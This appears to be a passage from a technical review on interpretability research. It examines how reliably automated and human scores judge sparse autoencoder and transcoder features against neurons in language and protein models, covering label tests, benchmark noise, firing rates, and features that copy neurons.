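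To compare these scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 passages in total. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding scoring. Embedding scoring takes little compute but is evidently considerably less accurate.

Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of Claude 3 Sonnet's features more directly, using a rubric. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, read text on which a feature was active and rated how well the feature's label fitted, from 0 for an irrelevant label to 3 for one that cleanly identified the activating text. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features the researchers chose for their straightforward meanings. The labels fitted strong activations very well but weaker ones less well. This may be because the features respond weakly to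 related ideas, or because the autoencoder or the labels are imperfect.

The rubric does not measure sensitivity, because the rater sees no text on which the feature is inactive. For the same reason, a label that is too broad can still score well. For example, "the word 'stop'" would fit every activation of EleutherAI's example feature, although most uses of "stop" do not activate it.

All these methods describe a feature by the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one feature whose activating text had no simple description, but activating the feature made the model produce words associated with reputation. A score based only on input text would understate how interpretable this feature is.

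### Scores that need no label

A label score depends on both the feature and its label. *DECODE* (2026) notes that explainers are prone to writing labels that do not match a feature's behaviour, so a low score may be due to a poor label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests, without labels, whether a reader can recognise what a feature's examples have in common.

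Their main test is intruder detection, in which the reader sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the intruder. Four passages activate the feature and come from the same decile of its activations, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Highlighting shows which tokens activate the feature, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens highlighted. Guessing gives 20% accuracy.

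Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest deciles. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The humans mostly did better than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns that people cannot see.

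This is good evidence that a language model can replace people in this task, but it is less precise about any one feature because the humans saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature on average. With 15 sets, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The raters were the researchers who designed the test, and all the features came from one very small model.

A feature can score well on intruder detection if a reader can recognise its pattern, even if the pattern is hard to put into words. Some polysemantic features score lower. If half of a feature's activations in a decile have one meaning and half another, seven out of eight random sets of four will contain both, which makes the intruder harder to identify. But a feature with one meaning in its strong deciles and another in its weak ones could still score well in each, since the four genuine examples always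 come from the same decile.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a test that can detect such changes in meaning. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If a feature is monosemantic, and binary in the sense that only its presence matters, passages from different deciles should look alike and accuracy should be near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. Accuracy was also far above chance for many other pairs of deciles. Most of these features therefore cannot be both binary and monosemantic.

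The features could still be monosemantic if their activation strength reflected the degree of some property, such as how formal a text is. In that case, a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to find as a weak example among strong ones. Instead, accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder was strong and the others were weak, possibly because weak examples are more varied, so one of them looks more out of place than the strong intruder does. Accuracy on the ordinary intruder test was still well above chance in the weakest deciles, so the weak activations are not just noise.

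Because intruder detection needs no label, researchers can use it on features that are hard to describe in ordinary language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The paper counts a feature as interpretable if accuracy is at least 50%, which is stricter than requiring accuracy significantly better than chance.

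Paulo and Belrose also tried an embedding score that takes less compute and needs no labels. It measures whether passages that activate a feature are closer to one another than to passages that don't. Most scores were close to the chance level of 0.5, though the strongest decile reached 0.64 to 0.70. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small embedding model's output reflects the passage as a whole and depends little on which token activates the feature.

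Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two related tests. In one, the sort eval, a language model sees the strongest examples of two features and one further passage, then predicts which feature the passage is more likely to activate. Features score well when the model can tell their meanings apart. This is easy when the two features are unrelated, so testing random pairs reveals little about whether an autoencoder's many similar features have distinct meanings.

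In the contrastive eval, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains a given concept. When a feature fires on only one of them, another model predicts which one. This tests whether the feature's meaning accounts for small differences between sentences. For example, a supposed "flower" feature may fire on one kind of flower but not another, and the examples that activate it most strongly may not reveal why.

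Anthropic chose the tests partly because their scores improved as the autoencoder's training loss fell, on the assumption that a lower loss means better features. The scores' correlation with the loss is therefore not independent evidence that either one measures feature quality. The researchers also warned against reading much into small differences in scores between autoencoder designs.

### Balanced tests and rare features

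Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used four of each. Real text is far less balanced, so a label that does well on a balanced test can be nearly useless for finding a rare feature.

Suppose a label flags 90% of the passages where a feature is active and 10% of those where it is inactive. On a test where half the passages are active, its accuracy is 90%, and 90% of its flags are right. If the feature is instead active on one passage in 1,000, then in a million passages the label flags 900 of the 1,000 active ones and 99,900 of the 999,000 inactive ones. Only 900 of its 100,800 flags are right, which is under 1%. For at least half its flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of inactive passages.

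This affects comparisons between features and neurons. If a neuron is active on half of all passages and its label has the same error rates, 90% of the flags will also be right in ordinary text. Two labels with equal scores on a balanced test can therefore differ greatly in precision on ordinary text, and the balanced test overstates precision more for narrow units.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a score falls when a label contains such errors. The test starts with a perfect label and either removes half of the correct flags or adds as many false flags as there are correct ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. For a concept present on one input in 1,000, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs falls from 100% to 75% when half the correct flags are missing. But it falls only to about 99.95% when half the flags are false, because the false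 flags are a tiny share of the inactive inputs. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls to 0.67 in both cases.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tried to run a model using feature activations that a language model had predicted from the features' labels. When a feature was inactive, the predictions were correct only about 80% of the time. In an autoencoder with 12,288 features, of which 32 are active on a token, about 2,450 inactive features would be wrongly predicted as active. The paper found that these false positives were the main reason for the model's poor performance.

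Harder inactive examples can make a balanced test more demanding. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 more in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. A label that only gives the general topic is more likely to fail on these harder passages. The test still doesn't measure precision in ordinary text. Measuring that would require many more inactive passages or a correction for the firing rate.

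### Noise in automated scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. SAEBench's automated interpretability score is a form of detection, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features. Chanin ran it five times on the same autoencoder and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the mean. With this much noise, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

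Averages can be this stable even if individual features' scores are not. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation of the average score fell to 0.002. If the errors are independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single feature's score.

Scores also vary with other parts of the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature activates highly only on the labelled concept. For every score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for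 less than 7%.

Average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, but the ranking of individual features was unstable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Differences between kinds of text cannot explain disagreement between random draws from the same source, though some features may behave differently on different kinds of text.

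Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable score and that fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed. But fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so no score is clearly best. With either score, averages over many features are more trustworthy than a list of the most interpretable features.

A score with low noise can still fail to distinguish between autoencoders if it differs little between them. Chanin compared four autoencoders with deliberately different designs and sparsity levels at many points in training. The spread in automated interpretability scores between autoencoders was only 1.8 times the variation from one point in training to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. Chanin also trained four closely related designs three times each. Differences between training runs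 and between points in training outweighed any effect of design on their interpretability scores. These scores can therefore detect large differences but are poorly suited to choosing between similar autoencoders.

Chanin also tested some SAEBench scores on synthetic activations with 16,384 known true features. Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few features, mostly gave higher scores to autoencoders whose directions were closer to the true ones. A test of whether removing features can eliminate a spurious correlation did much worse, ranking a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check the automated interpretability score this way because it requires real text, and the synthetic features have none. It is therefore unknown whether a higher interpretability score means an autoencoder has recovered the true features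 more accurately.

The interpretability score depends only on when features are active, so it doesn't measure whether their decoder directions are right. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained autoencoder, giving each feature another feature's direction but leaving its activations unchanged. The score stayed at 0.790, while an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694.

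## Comparisons with neurons and other directions

The belief that features are easier to interpret than raw directions comes largely from two studies from autumn 2023, both of which found a clear advantage for features. But one compared features with neurons that were active on nearly half of all tokens, and the other compared them mostly with directions that there was little reason to expect to be meaningful. To make the comparison with neurons fairer, researchers have since kept only the neurons' strongest activations, and on some tests most of the advantage has disappeared.

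### The first ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model with 4,096 features trained on those neurons' activations. They first excluded 168 features that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, which they could almost never interpret. The results therefore describe the remaining 89% of the features.

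One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated units without being told which were features and which were neurons. He formed an interpretation of each unit and scored intervals of its activation range out of 14. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the output tokens the unit made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

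This rubric partly rewards narrowness, so a unit that fired on every noun would lose points for specificity even if its label predicted its activity well. But that can't explain the result, because an interval with a score of 12 must have at least 9 of the 11 points unrelated to specificity. A bigger limitation is that the only rater had helped write the rubric.

Features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests. Claude 2 wrote a label for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for features. It also used the labels to judge which of 100 possible next tokens each unit makes more likely. Half were tokens that the unit does make more likely, and half were chosen at random. Claude 2 was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The token test is useful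 evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on the MLP's activations, not on their effect on the output, so training cannot have selected features for having sensible effects.

The activation test favoured features less when Bricken and colleagues changed how they weighted the examples. Half of the test passages came from places where the unit was active, so they tried weighting each example by how common it was in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then fell on random passages, where features were inactive on 88% of tokens on average and neurons on 54%. Many features' scores dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues considered these weighted scores misleading, because even a few false alarms greatly lower the score for a rare feature's label, while predicting zero almost everywhere can score well. The objection is reasonable if the aim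 is to learn what a feature responds to, but not if it is to find the feature in ordinary text.

### Comparisons in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream of the six-layer model Pythia-70M. They took 150 units each from a sparse autoencoder, the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve. Activations along these directions tend to be near zero on most inputs and large on a few, so ICA partly resembles sparse training.

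Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by simulation, using five passages that strongly activated the unit and five random ones. Sparse autoencoder features had the highest average score, but their lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly ahead of the alternatives. The researchers suggested that later features may be more complex, or may be best described by their effect on the output, an effect GPT-4 was not shown.

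The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, an arbitrary sample, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature's label covered both the number 5 and, at lower activations, personal names.

Including strongly activating passages in the test could have favored features, since it is fairly easy to tell a large activation from none. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring using only random passages. All the scores fell considerably, but features still scored highest, especially in the early layers. This version is probably unfair to features, because ten random passages of 64 tokens will often contain no strong activation of a unit that rarely activates.

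Features may also have an advantage because the encoder's bias can set weak activity along their directions to zero. The coordinates and random directions had only their negative values set to zero, so they would typically be active on a large share of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues reported a separate control indicating that this difference did not explain the features' higher scores. They also found that dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Features can thus be easy to label even when they don't outnumber the dimensions, although a small dictionary reconstructs the activations less accurately.

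Residual-stream coordinates, the most familiar baseline, were no easier to interpret than random directions, as one would expect if the axes are mostly arbitrary. In the MLP layers, where neurons are a more natural choice, many features were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features may have been active enough to score.

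### Choosing the right neurons

The neurons in an MLP layer form a privileged basis, but the coordinates of the layer's output are no more privileged than those of the residual stream, so it matters which of the two a comparison uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on circuits had compared features with the output coordinates instead of the neurons.

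A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. The task here was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributes to $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. They kept the units with the largest contributions and held all the others at their average activations. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is

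$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit held at its average. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit held and 3.8 with only the circuit left free, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's units at their averages, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

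Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates. Circuits made of autoencoder features were somewhat smaller still, but the gap between features and neurons closed when Arora and colleagues estimated contributions with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the slope of $m$ over several steps between two inputs, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP helped neurons much more than it helped features, so part of the features' earlier advantage came from how researchers searched for circuits.

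This result is mainly evidence of sparsity. It shows that few neurons matter for one task, but provides little evidence about how many meanings each neuron has. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and Korean text could belong to the agreement circuit, and the test wouldn't reveal its other meanings because the test sentences contain no chemistry or Korean. Someone labelling that neuron from ordinary text would still need a label that covers all three.

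The same caution applies to an earlier result in favour of features. Cunningham and colleagues studied text that mentions two people and ends with a phrase such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply the other person's name. They changed the model's prediction by copying activations from a sentence with a different name, and needed to copy fewer autoencoder features than principal components to get equally close to the model's prediction for that sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The experiment shows that sparse features concentrate the relevant information in fewer units than PCA does, but it did not include neurons.

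Arora and colleagues also looked at labels in a case study, where they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions by hand, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases, in ways that fitted the descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Some neurons evidently have simple roles that match their labels, but the selection left out 234 of the 257, so the study doesn't show how interpretable the typical neuron in a circuit is. They also say that a reasonably complete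 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons with only their strongest activations

Features differ from unmodified neurons in both direction and firing rate, so a fairer comparison keeps only the few most active neurons on each token, as TopK does for features.

Paulo and colleagues did this in their study of automatically written labels and still found sparse autoencoder features much more interpretable than the neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using a version of the same detection test. They kept the ten most active neurons on each token in a middle layer of each of two models. One of these, Gemma 2 2B, has 9,216 neurons per layer, so the average neuron stayed active on about one token in 920.

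| Units | Label score, Gemma 2 2B | Label score, Llama 3.1 8B | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 100% | 100% |
| Thresholded neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 16% | 24% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 | 70% | 59% |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | not tested | 64% | not tested |

Thresholding closed about 85% of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features in both models, so on this test most of the benefit of a sparse autoencoder is available without learning new directions. The remaining difference was 0.010 in each model. Chanin's audit of the same benchmark found that two single runs must differ by 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Scores also span a narrow range, since neurons in an untrained copy of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.679.

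Thresholded neurons are about as easy to label as the autoencoder's features, but they capture much less of the layer's output. In the table, the ten neurons that remain after thresholding account for only 16% of the variance in the output of Gemma's layer, compared with 70% for the features.

Ye and colleagues checked the scores by hand on Gemma 2 2B. One author reviewed 50 units of each kind, in random order and without knowing their source, by reading the ten passages that activated each one most. This reader saw a clear pattern in 14 unmodified neurons, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. The first three counts are too close to distinguish with samples of this size. The transcoder did better, but most of its extra units responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Reading only the strongest examples also tends to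 make polysemantic neurons look easier to interpret than they are.

The same author also tried to guess where each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the unmodified neurons but only 13% to 28% of the other kinds, compared with 25% expected by chance. The author could recognise the neurons by their small and highly variable activations. This raises a doubt about the earlier ratings by Bricken and colleagues, since a rater who sees activation values may be able to recognise an unlabelled neuron.

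### Strong activations and the full range

The disagreement between these studies may depend partly on which activations the test examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured strong activations and the wider range separately. They also changed what counts as one neuron. In most current models, the activation of an MLP neuron is a product:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x$$

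Here $x$ is the layer's input, $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{up}}$ are two weight vectors, and the function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For large positive $g$, therefore,

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of the two weight vectors, and strongly negative when it lies along their difference. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so the neuron can respond positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each sign as a separate unit. Pooling the signs would make a neuron look polysemantic even if each had a single meaning.

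Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sort evals, which test whether a judge can tell two units' passages apart, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten examples for each unit. When the examples came from the units' strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they came evenly from ten bands of activation strength, the neurons' scores were noticeably worse. They also found that a neuron's wider range of activations often formed several clusters, each coherent on its own, as one would expect of a polysemantic unit.

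Testing a label only on strong activations repeats the old mistake of judging a neuron by its best examples if the label is meant to describe the whole neuron. But if the analysis discards the weaker activations, the label only has to describe those that remain. It is then necessary to check whether the discarded activity affects the model's behavior.

A set of units that explains less variance can still preserve more of the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers with their most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. The resulting next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the layers, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. The correction accounts for part of this result, because thresholded neurons without it did badly on both measures.

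The weakness of neurons is clearer for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single unit that best detected each one. They then checked whether the passage that most activated that unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons. The chosen neuron could help distinguish a phrase from its near misses, but it responded more strongly to something else.

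The size of this advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with a nested objective, in which smaller subsets of the features must also reconstruct the output. It was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for the model's neurons. Neurons scored much higher in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them on each token. Its neurons reached 20.1%, close to the better Qwen transcoder, without any dictionary learning.

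In some cases, combining neurons clearly helps. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, none of them dedicated to the colour. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. On tokens where such a feature was active, a contributing neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from those for its unrelated uses. If the unrelated uses activated the neuron just as strongly, no threshold on that neuron alone would have isolated red.

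Bricken and colleagues found a similar example in a one-layer model. Their Arabic feature had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights were negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer, only one was in Arabic script. Keeping only the strongest activations would therefore have made an Arabic neuron harder to find. But they chose this feature because it was easy to analyse, so it shows that such cases exist, not how common they are.

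### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Surprisingly many transcoder features are near copies of neurons, given how often neurons are polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the directions of each feature with those of every neuron in the same layer. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, to the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

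Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of one public transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of the activations. The shares differ because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. A feature picked at random from the dictionary therefore usually doesn't match a neuron, but most of the features active on a typical token do.

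"Over half of activations in late layers" fairly describes many of the 13 transcoders in the study, but not all. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%. It was usually lower in early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neurons are more polysemantic and so make worse targets for the transcoder to copy.

Neuron features are still narrower than the neurons they match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, even counting the neuron only on tokens where it was among the 32 most active. The neuron's activation level also predicted well when the feature fired. For at least half of the neuron features, the neuron had at least a 97.7% chance of being more active on a random token where the feature fired than on one where it didn't. In these cases, the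 transcoder made a narrower unit mostly by dropping the neuron's weaker activations, and hardly changed the neuron's direction.

Ye and colleagues found less overlap in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, partly because they required a decoder similarity above 0.9. Only 527 pairs met that standard, or 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the transcoder's features. They also examined samples of about 50 from different groups by hand, and saw a clear pattern in 23 of the matched features, 20 of the transcoder features with no close neuron, and 9 of the neurons with no close transcoder feature. Transcoders may therefore tend to copy the neurons that are already easiest to interpret, though the features that were not copies were often interpretable too.

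It is less certain that those other features describe what the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the real MLP would change when the input changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two patterns of change was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same value, and all the remaining features together gave only about 0.05. This is a local test, and a feature that fails it could still describe something real in the activations. But the result suggests that a feature with a good label may do little to explain how the layer computes its output.

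They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With the TopK design and about 32,000 features, 78% of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features. Many of the other features had stayed near their random starting directions. With JumpReLU and 262,000 features, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the features that JumpReLU learned reliably were therefore not copies of single neurons, and nobody has yet explained what they are.

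### How far the transcoder results extend to sparse autoencoders

Copying neurons is especially useful for a transcoder because neurons are the steps of the computation it has to reproduce. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs its own input vector, so an encoder that detects what a neuron detects helps only if the neuron's effect is also a good building block for that vector.

The comparison also depends on where the autoencoder reads its activations. If it reads the neurons directly, as in Bricken and colleagues' experiments, it could copy them by placing its features along the axes. Neel Nanda replicated that work on a different one-layer model and found that this was uncommon. A single neuron largely accounted for the direction of 4% of features, and between 2 and 10 neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. However, he counted features, not activations, and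 in transcoders a similarly small share of features can account for most of the activity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two autoencoders, each with 262,144 features, on the MLP output of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B. With a looser threshold of 0.5, 4.4% of features matched a neuron's output direction, and these features accounted for 19.2% of activations. They were also much more reproducible, with 83.4% appearing in both autoencoders, compared with 1.2% of the other features. These autoencoders therefore copy neurons, as transcoders do, but copying accounts for far less of what they do. The result comes from one layer and one design.

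The most direct evidence about sparse autoencoders comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested them on MLP outputs and found almost no advantage in label scores over thresholded neurons. Their result may not hold for the residual stream, where researchers train many autoencoders. The stream is the sum of many layers' outputs, so no single set of neurons corresponds to it, and its own coordinates are a poor substitute for neurons. Among the raw directions that Cunningham and colleagues tested in the residual stream, ICA did best, and by layer 4 of their small model it matched the autoencoders.

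## Whether the narrowest features are the easiest to label

Comparing features with one another, instead of with neurons, also tests whether narrowness makes them easier to label. Firing rates vary widely within a single autoencoder, and if narrowness helps, the features that fire least often should have the best labels. Few studies report this relationship, and their results differ in direction. The results suggest that very common and extremely rare features are both harder to label than those in between, though how researchers chose and tested features in each study could explain part of its results.

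### Firing rate and interpretability within one autoencoder

Labels work much better for some features than for others, even within one autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested labels for every feature in two autoencoders with 32,768 features each. The average detection score was 0.72, but a quarter of the features scored below 0.62 and another quarter above 0.80. For comparison, Ye and colleagues found an average gap of only 0.07 between unmodified neurons and autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B.

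In the protein model Boltz-1, the features that fired most often were the hardest to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* studied an autoencoder with 2,048 features, of which 256 are active on each residue (an amino acid in the protein's chain). The average feature is therefore active on 12.5% of residues, which is very broad, although the paper counts a feature as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum activation. It reports that almost no features in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable, but gives no figures for that band. The paper then sampled features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate. Of the 141 it could test, 17 reached the required 50% accuracy on intruder detection. A lower firing rate seems to have helped, but most of these rarer features still failed.

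Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found the opposite relationship in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their autoencoders had 30,000 features, with 64 active on each image, so the average feature was active on about one image in 470. They measured a feature's clarity by the similarity among the 20 images that activated it most strongly. Features that fired more often tended to be clearer, which the researchers noted contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. This correlation was weaker than the one between clarity and activation strength, which was 0.75 in the model they examined most closely.

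The clarity measure may favour common features. If a feature is active on 40 images, its top 20 are half of all the images that activate it, and some of those activations are probably weak. If it is active on 40,000 images, its top 20 are the most extreme 0.05%. Since strong activations are usually more coherent than weak ones, the second feature could look clearer without being more coherent overall. Dreyer and colleagues also left out features with fewer than 20 activations, about 42% of the dictionary in the same model, so the correlation does not cover the rarest features.

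The two results are also compatible, because the autoencoders cover different ranges of firing rates. The average feature is active about 60 times as often in the Boltz-1 autoencoder as in the CLIP ones. Interpretability could rise with firing rate among rare features and fall with it among very common ones.

Firing rate may also matter less than reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose found that features that recurred in more training runs had higher label scores on average, although many that appeared in only one run also scored well. In the Boltz-1 sample, 9 of the 17 most reproducible features passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the other 124. However, reproducible features may also fire more often, since Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only for the most common true features.

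### Why rare features can score well

A rare feature is easy to tell apart from random text, and this can raise its score even if its label is poor. The label test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 passages per feature. Ten are random, two contain the feature's strongest activations, and two come from a sample weighted towards stronger activations. The random passages will almost never activate a rare feature, so a judge that answers "inactive" every time is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. This is close to the 0.694 that Chanin measured for an autoencoder with random weights. A label that fits only the two passages with the strongest activations raises the score to 86%. If a feature is active in 30% of passages, about three of the ten random ones will activate it too, and the judge has to identify them from the label.

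Always answering "inactive" scores no better than chance on a balanced test, but a label that gives only the general topic can still separate a rare feature's passages from random text. Random text is more likely to contain near misses for a broad feature than for a rare one.

Rare features also have fewer examples that could contradict their labels. Suppose 90% of a feature's activations have one meaning and 10% have another. A random sample of five activations will miss the second meaning 59% of the time, while a sample of 100 will almost certainly include it. The few activations of a rare feature may also come from the same document, which would make them look more alike than activations from a wider sample.

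A rare feature may fire on a single token. Its label is then easy to write and predicts its activity well, but searching the text for that token would reveal the same pattern. The Boltz-1 study shows how much such simple patterns can affect a score. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relied mostly on which amino acids, the nearest equivalent of tokens there, the passages highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right on 36.3% of trials, slightly more than Claude's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. When the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine examples, Claude's accuracy fell to 15%, below the 20% expected by chance.

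Some of these features were still informative. One fired on the amino acid histidine almost only within a three-residue motif, and detected 9 of the 23 copies of that motif in the data. The intruder test did not distinguish this feature from one that responds to a single amino acid wherever it occurs. The test prompted Claude to start from the amino acid's identity, which probably made the problem worse.

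### Wider dictionaries and lower L0

Changing an autoencoder's width or L0 changes how often its average feature fires, so either change gives indirect evidence about narrowness. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Averaged over autoencoders with an L0 between 40 and 200, label scores generally rose with width for every design. At an L0 of 80, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 lowers the average firing rate from about 2% to 0.12%. Reducing L0 also lowers the average firing rate, and in their experiments it often improved label scores too.

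Both results could arise because narrower features are easier to label, or from the test itself, which favours rare features because 10 of its 14 passages are random. Widening the dictionary also changes its directions, so comparing widths cannot isolate the effect of firing rate. Later experiments vary sparsity at a fixed width.

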